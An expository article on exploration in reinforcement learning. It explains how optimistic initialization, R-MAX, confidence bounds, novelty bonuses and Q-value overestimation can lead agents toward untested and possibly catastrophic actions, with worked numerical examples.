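# Optimism under uncertainty and the pull of exploring agents toward untested catastrophic actions

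## How a learning agent values actions, and when a mistake is final

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a number that measures how good the result was, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. It has no list of correct actions, so it eventually has to take actions whose results it does not know, and much of the field's theory concerns when it should. Many methods assign a high estimated value to actions the agent has never tried, some by design and some through estimation error, which leads the agent to try them.

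Most of the time this does no harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the exception with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping to get better at it, but it could also push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. If it has never done so, its experience contains nothing about what would happen. Pushing the mop into the outlet is then an untested action, one that the agent has never, or almost never, taken in the kind of situation it now faces. Amodei and colleagues point out that in a video game the harm from a bad action is limited, because the agent only loses some score or takes some damage. In an office, a bad action may destroy the robot or leave it in a state it cannot get out of.

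### States, rewards and Q-values

The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process. A state describes the agent's circumstances, such as where the robot stands, what is on the floor and how much charge remains. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward (the number mentioned above) and moves to a new state. The reward and the new state may be partly random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent, for every state, either one action or a probability for each action.

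An agent can't choose well by looking only at the next reward, because an action can bring a high reward now and ruin everything afterwards. It therefore tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, usually with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value, and one twenty steps away for about 12 percent. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, offers a more intuitive reading, in which the agent acts as if each step had a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore plans as if it had roughly ten steps to live. The designer's choice of γ matters for safety, since a small γ gives almost no weight to harm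 that arrives late, and γ = 0 ignores everything after the next reward.

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. (The literature also uses the term for the true quantity being estimated.) An agent with good Q-values needs no further planning, because it can follow the greedy policy of taking the action with the highest Q-value.

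To obtain the estimates, the agent exploits a relation known as Bellman's equation: the value of an action now equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that comes next. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with what the equation implies, and moves the estimate part of the way:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

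Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's estimate for mopping a corridor in long strokes is 4. It mops this way, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a state whose best action has an estimated value of 5. The reward plus the discounted value of that action is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so with η = 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.15. Over many such steps, the estimates converge to the true values in favourable conditions.

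The agent corrects one estimate using another, so if the 5 was wrong, some of that error is now in the estimate for the corridor. The correction applies to the action the agent took. If the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, an action it never takes keeps the value the designer entered at the start. If a neural network computes the Q-values, the value for an untested action is extrapolated from other states and actions, and it may change as the network learns about those. In both cases, the value is not based on any experience of the action itself.

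### Exploration, recorded data and resets

A greedy agent that has found an acceptable way of mopping may repeat it forever and never discover a similar but better one. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) describe both sides of the exploration–exploitation trade-off. An agent that has seen only a small part of its environment makes bad decisions because it knows too little, while an agent that is gathering knowledge gives up reward it could have had.

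The crudest way to explore is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and ten actions, every action has at least a 1 percent chance at each step, including the one involving the outlet. Over a thousand steps, we can expect the robot to take each action ten times or more, if it survives. Amin and colleagues list the repeated selection of unsafe actions among the drawbacks of random exploration. Their survey contrasts it with directed exploration, in which the agent uses what it has learned to seek out actions that it has rarely taken or that promise the most information. Directed exploration is more efficient but not obviously safer. Amodei and colleagues suspect that an agent that coherently pursues a bad plan could do more damage than one that acts at random.

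All of this assumes that the agent can make new trials. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as a hospital's records of past treatments. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023) also distinguishes the two settings by their aims: online, the agent should lose as little as possible over the whole run of trials, whereas offline it only has to end up with a nearly optimal policy. Learning from records is safe while it lasts because the agent takes no actions. But the agent must still assign values to treatments that are not in the records, and it cannot check those values during learning.

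Resets matter just as much. Many tasks come in episodes, as when a game ends and a new one begins from a starting position, while others continue without a break. A reset removes the consequences of a mistake but lets the agent keep what it learned, so an agent that crashes a simulated helicopter loses only the rest of that episode. An accident on a real street can't be reset. Researchers rely heavily on resets, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes periodic resets as one form of learning theory's assumption that every error is recoverable.

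### Lack of data and randomness

An agent can be uncertain about an action for two separate reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Someone who flips it many times learns the probability of heads more and more precisely, but the next flip stays just as random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the same distinction with Tetris. An agent that has never seen the game can learn how it works by playing, but no amount of playing will let it predict the random shape of the next piece.

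An agent has a reason to explore only when it lacks data, because trying an action can provide data but can't make a random outcome predictable. If the agent knows that a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5 per pull, it has nothing left to learn from that lever. It can still learn by pulling a lever that nobody has ever pulled.

In practice, randomness and lack of data occur together, which is a problem when harms are rare. An action that ends in disaster once in a thousand tries has about a 95 percent chance of getting through fifty tries without incident. The disaster is random, but the agent doesn't know how often it happens because it has too little data, and fifty safe trials do little to change that. The definition of an untested action therefore has to include actions that the agent has *almost* never taken.

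### Traps, catastrophes and regret

A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered, and it need not be bad. If the robot breaks a mug, no policy can make the mug whole again, but work in the office continues. A catastrophe is an outcome so bad and so hard to reverse that later good performance cannot make up for it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car crash, which superb driving afterward does not make up for. Irreversible changes are everywhere and only a small subset of them are catastrophes, so "never do anything you cannot undo" is too strict a rule for a robot that has to get work done.

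Much of the theory of exploration rules out traps by assuming ergodicity, which means that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is final. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an environment poses no real danger. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the assumption allows an algorithm to explore simply by favouring states it has rarely visited, but it is doubtful because most physical systems would break before the agent had explored them to any reasonable extent.

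Writers on exploration use "ergodic" more loosely than probability theorists do. They mean that *some* suitable policy leads from any state to any other. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the stricter sense, which applies to a Markov chain, a process with no choices left in it. Such a chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not lock into a fixed cycle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a less strict condition, called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a while, and then switches to the best policy, loses less and less by its late start as time goes on. The agent need not be able to get back to where it was, as long as something nearly as good remains within reach.

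To measure how much an agent loses by its mistakes, theorists use regret, the reward lost compared with a reference policy. With the best policy as the reference, the regret of a policy π after m steps is

$$R_m(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big]$$

in which the two expectations give the total reward that π′ and π respectively collect on average. Unlike a Q-value, this sum does not discount: a loss at step 1,000 counts as much as a loss at step 1. An agent that earns 0.5 per step where 1 was available has a regret of 50 after a hundred steps. What theorists usually want is regret that grows more slowly than time, for then the average loss per step shrinks towards zero and the agent has, in a reasonable sense, learned the task. Regret that grows in proportion to time means that it never does, and one step into a bad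 trap is enough to produce it.

Whether a measure of performance keeps counting an irreversible mistake depends on what it compares the agent with. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state. The mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to choose an action in its place. If the agent wrecks the car on the first day and the mentor would not have, the agent's regret keeps growing. Other measures compare the agent only with the best that could be done from its current state. One of these is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to eventually meet that standard. Cohen and colleagues point out the odd result that an agent caught in a trap is acting optimally, since even the best policy would do no better from there.

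### Two levers

In a simple example, an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. It knows that the first pays 0.5 every time. It has never pulled the second, which pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and nothing it has seen indicates which. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pulling the first lever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and always pulling the second is worth either 10 or 0.

The example resembles what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* traces to earlier work by Marcus Hutter. In that problem, the agent must choose between two actions it cannot tell apart, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The example adds a safe but mediocre alternative, the known lever. The agent is uncertain about the second lever only because it lacks data, so a single pull resolves the uncertainty.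 But whether the bad version of the second lever is a trap depends on whether the agent can go back to the first lever after a disappointing pull.

The agent must value the second lever before it has any evidence about it, and it can follow one of two opposite rules. Under optimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent values each action at the upper end of what the evidence allows, here 10, so it pulls the untested lever. R-MAX works this way, as do methods that add an exploration bonus to the reward for rarely tried actions. Under pessimism in the face of uncertainty, the agent uses the lower end, here 0, and stays with the lever it knows. Conservative methods in offline reinforcement learning apply this rule by marking down or forbidding actions that hardly appear in the records.

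## Optimism by design: high starting values, confidence bounds and novelty bonuses

The simplest way to make an agent optimistic is optimistic initialization, which means filling its table of Q-values with high numbers before it starts. In the two-lever example no reward exceeds 1, so with γ = 0.9 no action can be worth more than 10, and the designer enters 10 for every action. Experience can only lower these starting values. The actions that the agent has hardly tried therefore keep the highest values, so even a greedy agent tries them. Confidence bounds and novelty bonuses produce a similar effect by other means.

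### High starting values and R-MAX

An inflated estimate can take a long time to come down. Suppose the agent has settled on 5 for the first lever and still has 10 for the second, which pays nothing, and can return to the levers after each pull. It pulls the second lever and receives 0. Its best estimate for the next pull is still 10, so Bellman's equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate drops from 10 to 9.9. Every further pull takes off another 1 percent, and the agent makes 69 worthless pulls before the estimate falls below 5. Szita and Lőrincz (2008) mention this slowness in *The many faces of optimism* as a drawback of starting values that are too high.

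Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, instead put the optimism in the agent's model of the environment, which records the reward each action brings in each state and where it leads. The model starts with no data, so their algorithm, R-MAX, adds an imaginary state in which every action gives the maximum reward forever, and assumes that every unknown action leads straight there. The agent follows the best policy for this model. Once it has tried an action in a state a set number of times, it marks that pair as known, replaces the assumption with the frequencies it has observed, and works out a new policy.

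R-MAX therefore values the untested lever at 10 whatever the truth: a reward of 1 now, and 1 at every step in the imaginary state. The first pull does not settle the matter either. The algorithm records the reward of 0 at once, but it keeps the transition to the imaginary state until the agent has made the set number of tries. So the value of a lever that has just paid nothing drops only to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent goes on pulling it. (Brafman and Tennenholtz average rewards over a fixed number of steps instead of discounting them, which makes no difference to the outcome here.)

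The R-MAX proof requires many tries of each action in each state. The main term in that number is (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps a good policy needs for its average reward to settle, R the maximal reward and ε the tolerated error. With ten states, T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion tries. In practice people set the number far lower. For example, the R-MAX results that Szita and Lőrincz compile come from runs of only 5,000 steps.

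Some of those results show how much reward persistent exploration can bring. In a small test problem called RiverSwim, a swimmer moves among six positions in a river. Swimming downstream always works, and the lowest position gives a reward of 5 per step. Swimming upstream succeeds only 30 percent of the time, but the highest position gives 10,000 per step. A swimmer who stays at the lowest position collects about 25,000 in 5,000 steps, whereas R-MAX averages about 3 million. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, an ε-greedy agent that explored randomly with ε = 0.2 found the main goal in none of 20 runs. The optimistic algorithm that Szita and Lőrincz propose, a relative of R-MAX, found it in all 20. The maze also contained punishing squares, but each subtracted only 10 points, while the goal gave 1,000.

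Before Brafman and Tennenholtz, textbooks treated optimism as an ad hoc trick that happened to work. Their proof relies on the fact that the best policy for the fictitious model, when followed in the real environment, either earns nearly the optimal average reward or soon leads the agent to a state-action pair it does not yet know. The number of pairs is finite, so the agent eventually runs out of unknown ones, and the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

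Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. They argue that no algorithm without prior knowledge can guess the right action, or recognise it as right until it has tried the others and compared the results. They therefore expect an agent to learn good behaviour only for states that it can visit many times, and they consider their results interesting mainly under the ergodicity assumption.

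In 2016, Amodei and colleagues warned that common exploration policies such as ε-greedy and R-MAX "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations", meaning situations that destroy the agent or leave it stuck. They also doubted that an agent has to start with no knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little knowledge of tigers to see which is safer. The original R-MAX does not use such knowledge, because its initial model gives the tiger and the book the same maximal value.

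### Upper confidence bounds

R-MAX sorts actions into known and unknown. Confidence bounds instead reduce the optimism gradually as the agent tries an action more often, so an action it has tried twice gets a large margin and one it has tried a thousand times gets a small one.

The standard example is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed for a row of gambling machines. Each machine pays random rewards between 0 and 1, and the player does not know the averages. One of the three, Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of slides, gives the rule in two lines: play each machine once, and after that always play the machine with the highest index. The index of machine j is

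$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

where x̄ⱼ is the average reward from that machine so far, nⱼ is the number of times the agent has played it, and n is the number of plays on all machines together.

Suppose the agent has made 100 plays, 90 on a machine that has paid 0.6 on average and 10 on a machine that has paid 0.2. The first machine's index is 0.6 + √(2 ln 100 / 90), or about 0.92. The second's is 0.2 + √(2 ln 100 / 10), or about 1.16, which is more than any machine can pay. UCB1 therefore plays the second machine, despite its worse record. If that machine keeps paying 0.2, the agent returns to the better one after eight more plays. It will eventually try the worse machine again, because ln n keeps growing and slowly raises the index of any machine the agent isn't playing.

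The square root comes from a standard inequality about averages. For any given number of plays of a machine, the chance that its true average is above its index is at most 1/n⁴, or one in a hundred million when n = 100. The index is therefore almost always at least as high as the true average.

This makes UCB1 efficient. For two machines with true averages of 0.6 and 0.2, Auer and colleagues' bound limits the regret after a million plays to about 278. An ε-greedy agent that keeps ε at 0.1 loses about 20,000, since it plays the worse machine on one play in twenty. A regret of 278 still allows almost 700 plays of the worse machine, at a loss of 0.4 each. Some of these are unavoidable. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 proof by Lai and Robbins that a method with this kind of guarantee must keep playing every inferior machine indefinitely, with the number of those plays growing with the logarithm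 of the total.

In an environment with states, unlike with a gambling machine, the agent must also allow for its uncertainty about where actions lead. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extend confidence bounds to this case with an algorithm called UCRL2. It estimates the average reward and transition probabilities of every action in every state, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. Among all the environments that fit within these margins, it picks the one in which an agent could collect the most reward, and follows a policy that is nearly optimal there. It keeps to that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, and then recalculates everything.

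Optimism about transitions means counting on good luck. Suppose a robot has taken a shortcut fifty times and had one accident, so the estimated accident probability is 2 percent. If the margin of error includes zero, the shortcut is free of accidents in one of the plausible environments, and UCRL2 plans for that environment if it allows the highest reward.

With probability 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

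$$34 \cdot D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

for an environment with S states and A actions. D is the diameter, the average number of steps that an agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, taken for the pair of states where this number is largest. Jaksch and colleagues explain why it has to appear. Exploration can take the agent into a "bad part" of the environment, and getting back to a good part may take up to D steps. If there is no way back, D is infinite and the formula promises nothing.

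Even with a small diameter, the formula mainly describes how fast regret grows. With 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below the most an agent could lose only after nearly five billion steps.

### Why optimism limits regret

A short argument lies behind these guarantees. It is easiest to follow for the gambling machines. Let μ(a) be the true average reward of action a and U(a) its optimistic value, and suppose that U(a) is at least as high as μ(a) for every action. The agent takes the action with the highest optimistic value, aₜ. If a* is the action that is truly best, then

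$$\mu(a^*) \le U(a^*) \le U(a_t) \quad\text{and so}\quad \mu(a^*) - \mu(a_t) \le U(a_t) - \mu(a_t)$$

The left side of the last inequality is what the agent loses on this step by not taking the best action. The right side is how much it overrated the action it took. If it overrated the action only slightly, it has lost almost nothing, and if it overrated it by a lot, the results will pull U(aₜ) down.

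UCB1 limits how much reward the agent can lose by overrating actions. Barring bad luck, the agent overrates an action by at most twice the square-root term in the index, a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of times the agent has taken that action. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n. A hundred tries of an action can therefore lose at most twenty times as much reward as the first try can, and ten thousand tries at most two hundred times as much. Adding up these limits over all actions gives a limit on the total regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps.

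An agent that underestimates an untested lever gets no such correction. If it values the lever at 0, it never pulls it. If the lever would actually give a reward of 1, the agent misses out on 0.5 at every step and never sees evidence of its mistake. This asymmetry is the main reason to prefer optimism. The argument assumes that a disappointing pull reduces reward only on the step where it happens, which is true as long as the agent can choose again from the same position afterwards.

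### Why a worse disaster does not lower the value

An optimistic value reflects only the upper end of what the evidence allows. Suppose the bad version of the second lever pays −100 per pull instead of 0. If the agent thinks the two versions equally likely and can return to the first lever after one bad pull, trying the second lever is worth 10 in the good case and −100 + 0.9 × 5 = −95.5 in the bad case. The average is −42.75, far below the first lever's 5, so an agent that weighed both cases would not pull the second lever. But its optimistic value is still 10, no matter how large the loss in the bad case.

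A wider range of possible harm can make the agent more willing to try rarely tried actions. UCB1 assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and Jaksch and colleagues note that for other rewards their regret bounds grow in proportion to the width of the range. The margins of error grow in the same way. If the designer accepts that the worst reward might be −999 instead of 0, the range grows from 1 to 1,000, and a margin with the same statistical guarantee has to be a thousand times as wide. The agent then adds a thousand times as much to the average of a rarely tried action, even though only the worst case has changed. The designer can cap the total at the highest possible reward, but the agent would still need a million times as many tries to narrow its margin to the same width.

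### Bonuses for novelty

An agent that learns from images can't keep a table of states, since it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to compute the values or the policy, often encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar states. The agent then learns its values from the reward and the bonus together. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), for example, the bonus is part of the target towards which the agent moves its Q-value. An action therefore gains value even if it leads to something new only several steps later.

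When the agent can count its visits to each state, the bonus can be a simple function of the count n. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work that used 1/n and 1/√n. For images, researchers have replaced counts with pseudo-counts. They calculate these from a model's estimate of how probable an image is, given the images so far, and how that estimate changes when the agent sees the image once more. An image the agent has never seen can have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

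Another way is to train a network to make predictions and reward the agent for the network's errors, which tend to be larger in unfamiliar situations. But if the network predicts the next image, the agent also gets a bonus for randomness that learning cannot remove, so a television showing static would attract it indefinitely. Burda and colleagues saw something like this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly obstacles and rewards hundreds of steps apart. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. An agent with this kind of bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the network could not predict whether the agent's next step would take it across the boundary.

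Burda and colleagues propose random network distillation (RND), which uses a deterministic prediction task. One neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network trains on the images the agent has encountered and learns to reproduce those numbers. The agent receives the second network's error as a bonus, which is small for images like the ones it has trained on and usually large for others. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, training the second network mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

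In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the RND bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In another Atari game, Pitfall!, agents found no positive reward with or without the bonus.

A novelty bonus differs from an optimistic estimate of reward, although the two often lead to the same behaviour. An agent with an optimistic estimate pulls an untested lever because the lever might give a reward of 1 every time. An agent with a novelty bonus receives the bonus for pulling the lever, whatever reward the lever gives. This agent may accurately estimate an action's harm and take the action anyway, because the bonus is larger. Szita and Lőrincz keep the two apart by giving the agent one value function for reward and another for exploration. The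 designer can then turn off exploration at any time by setting the weight of the second to zero.

The distinction is less sharp for bonuses based on counts. The square-root term in UCB1 is itself a bonus for rarely played machines, and Szita and Lőrincz describe a method whose bonus comes directly from confidence intervals. The size of these bonuses reflects how much better the action could still turn out to be, while the RND error reflects only how unfamiliar an image is.

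Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1/√n for its nth contact with some hazard, and each contact does harm that subtracts 0.2 from its reward. Its alternatives give no reward and are too familiar to bring a bonus. The first contact gives a net reward of 0.8 and the fourth 0.3, and the net reward reaches zero at the 25th, where 1/√25 = 0.2. The hazard therefore stays attractive for about 25 contacts, which do a total harm of 5. If the designer doubles the bonus, the number of contacts rises to 100.

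A larger penalty shortens the series of contacts. At 0.5 per contact, the bonus exactly offsets the penalty at the fourth contact. But if the agent can learn the penalty only from contact, no penalty is large enough to prevent the first contact, when the bonus is largest, and one contact with a fatal hazard is enough to kill.

### Agents that seek out danger

Burda and colleagues found that once their trained agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, the agents often began to interact repeatedly with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that because dangerous states are hard to reach, they may be rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones, so the bonus for them stays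 higher.

Their record of the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge fits this explanation. They label four of its spikes as lost lives and eight as narrow escapes from an enemy. Other spikes mark difficult obstacles or objects the agent picked up.

A design decision may have contributed. The agent estimates its future score and its future novelty bonuses separately. The score estimate stops at "game over", but the novelty estimate continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues defend this with the example of a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If losing the game reduced all her future reward to zero, she might become too cautious, even though she would only have to replay the beginning. In runs without any reward for score, agents trained this way explored more rooms than agents whose novelty estimate stopped when the game ended. The reasoning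 is sound for a video game, but an agent that has already collected every reward it knows how to get has little score left to lose, and it can still expect novelty bonuses after dying.

The evidence is thin, however. Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour in a single paragraph and do not test their explanation. They give no figures for how often it occurred and no comparison with agents trained without the bonus. An agent that can repeatedly jump over a skull is fairly good at surviving, so the observation suggests an attraction to rare situations near danger more than to death. The behaviour also occurred in games that restart after every loss.

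### Novelty bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, call RND a standard component of modern reinforcement learning. Its prediction error serves as a bonus that draws an agent towards the unfamiliar when it can make new trials, and as a penalty that keeps it away in offline learning. The networks can be the same for both, with the sign of the error determining whether unfamiliarity counts for or against an action. Researchers now use both versions with language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) adds an RND bonus to training on mathematical problems, while *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a prediction error of the same type from the scores of unfamiliar outputs.

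RND can miss novelty, because a predictor that learned to copy the random network everywhere would give low scores even to inputs it had never seen. Burda and colleagues considered this objection and concluded from their test with digits that ordinary training doesn't generalise so far. Jeong and colleagues show that it can. They trained the two networks on points arranged in a ring and found low novelty scores in the empty middle. The random network varies too little in the directions that are hard for the predictor to learn, so the predictor matches it even where there is no data. To fix this, they replace the random network with a set of random waves whose fineness the designer can choose, and they report better results on Atari games, simulated robot manipulation and offline benchmarks. Without a fix, an agent with a novelty bonus overlooks some of the unfamiliar actions it should investigate,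 and a novelty penalty fails to deter an agent from some of those it should avoid.

Other researchers want to estimate uncertainty about long-term value directly, as the theory of confidence bounds suggests. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, describe existing attempts with neural networks as brittle. In their tests, common methods became unjustifiably confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Their own algorithm, DEVOTE, trains two policies. One maximises the estimated value. The other, which makes all the agent's choices during training, maximises that value plus a multiple of the novelty the agent could go on to reach. Diaz-Bone and colleagues report that DEVOTE reaches new states more effectively than strong competitors and earns more reward on difficult simulated control tasks. One of their main measures is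 coverage, the share of possible states that the agent reaches, which counts a harmful state as much as any other.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes a small test of novelty as a warning of danger. The agent was supposed to keep its safety costs within a budget, and the experiment replaced its danger score, which came from a model that interprets images, with RND novelty. The novelty score stayed small throughout training, and every run ended over budget. The experiment was not a controlled comparison, and it did not measure whether novelty and danger coincided from one step to the next. The networks also received only readings of the agent's own body and movement. One plausible reason for the failure is that a hazard the agent keeps running into becomes familiar, so its novelty score falls even though the hazard is as dangerous as before.

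## Overestimation: optimism that nobody intended

An agent with no exploration bonus and modest starting values can still overrate actions it has hardly tried, because it takes the maximum in Bellman's equation over estimates that contain errors. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 5, and each estimate is independently off by 1, upward or downward with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 6 unless both errors are negative, which happens one time in four, so it averages 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5. An agent that uses the larger estimate as the value of its best action is therefore 0.5 too high on average. This tendency is called maximization bias, and the upward error it produces is called overestimation. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) related it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overrated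 the item most.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for a simple case. They assumed that a state offers n actions with the same true value, and that the errors in the estimates are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. One application of Bellman's equation then gives a result that is too high, on average, by

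$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, errors of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the bias is 0.9 × 4/6 = 0.6. With two actions it is 0.3, and with a hundred it is 0.88. The bias is smaller when the true values differ, and it disappears if the best action is so far ahead that errors can't change which action ranks first. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little overestimation in board games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many movements are about equally good.

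Overestimation can occur even when the errors are not uniform or independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) considers m equally good actions whose estimation errors sum to zero but have a mean square of C. It proves that the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever caused the errors.

### How the error spreads

The agent uses the inflated maximum to update its estimate for the action that led to the state, and then uses that estimate to update earlier ones. Suppose every state along a route has five equally good actions, and the network that computes the values makes new errors at each update. The estimate one step back is too high by 0.6. At the next step back, 0.9 × 0.6 of that bias carries over and the new errors add another 0.6, making 1.14. Further back, the bias approaches 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, although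 no single error is larger than 1.

If all values rose by the same amount, the agent would still rank its actions correctly, but in practice some rise more than others. Thrun and Schwartz consider tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Because of discounting, a state one step closer to the goal is worth only slightly more than the one before it, so a small upward error can reverse their order and send the agent the wrong way. In one unfavourable case, with five actions and a goal sixty steps away, the agent can be expected to fail unless every error stays below about 0.0094. In their experiments with a simulated robot, one of several kinds of function approximator often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, though the robot's total reward could never exceed 1.

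Overestimation can also persist for actions that the agent has tried very often. Van Hasselt had agents learn to play roulette with 170 possible one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, and the option to leave the table for a reward of zero. After 100,000 updates of every action, ordinary Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With his learning rate of 1/n for the nth update and γ = 0.95, an error shared by all the bets fades so slowly that more than half of it remains after 100,000 updates. A learning rate that fell more slowly brought the estimates down to about $9.60, but the agent would still prefer betting to leaving.

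### Why untested actions gain most

The agent picks the action with the largest estimate, so an action is more likely to be chosen if its estimate varies a lot. If the result of a single trial typically differs from the true value by 3, the average of 100 trials typically differs by only 0.3. A well-tested action is therefore unlikely to look much better than it is.

Suppose the agent knows one action well and correctly values it at 5. It also has ten untested actions that are truly worth 0, and its estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. Each untested action has about a 4.8 percent chance of looking better than 5, because its error would have to exceed 1.67 standard deviations. The chance that at least one of the ten looks better is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39 percent. With 100 untested actions, the chance is about 99 percent, and the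 highest estimate averages about 7.5. A greedy agent with that many options will almost certainly choose a worthless action over the good one.

*ADDQ* (2025) derives a similar dependence for Q-learning itself. In a small test problem with k actions whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the overestimation after n episodes is at least on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. The bound grows with the number of actions because each action gets fewer trials and the largest error is picked from a bigger set. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound, provided the agent keeps trying all the actions.

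The example makes the favourable assumption that estimates are centred on each action's true value. A network's extrapolations need not be. If one of the ten actions destroys the robot and is worth −100, but the network estimates its value as it does for the nine harmless ones, that action has the same 4.8 percent chance of looking better than the known action.

### One estimate to choose, another to value

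Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of Q-values and trains each on different experiences. To update the first table, the agent finds the action with the highest value in that table for the next state, but uses the second table's value for that action. An action may rank highest in the first table only because random error inflated its value there, but that error doesn't make the second table more likely to overestimate it. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than standard Q-learning.

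But the second table values whichever action the first one chose, which may be the wrong one. In the example with ten untested actions, the first table picks the known action 61 percent of the time and a worthless one 39 percent of the time, so the second table's value averages 0.61 × 5, or about 3.1. The single maximum averages about 5.5. The true value is 5, so double Q-learning underestimates here by more than the single maximum overestimates. Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning's estimate is never too high on average, and that it is too low whenever the agent might pick an inferior action.

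Double Q-learning corrects the values that the agent passes back to earlier states. It does less to correct the agent's choice among the untested actions. In van Hasselt's experiments, the agent chose actions using the average of its two tables. If the tables split the same experience, that average is about as noisy as a single table trained on all of it.

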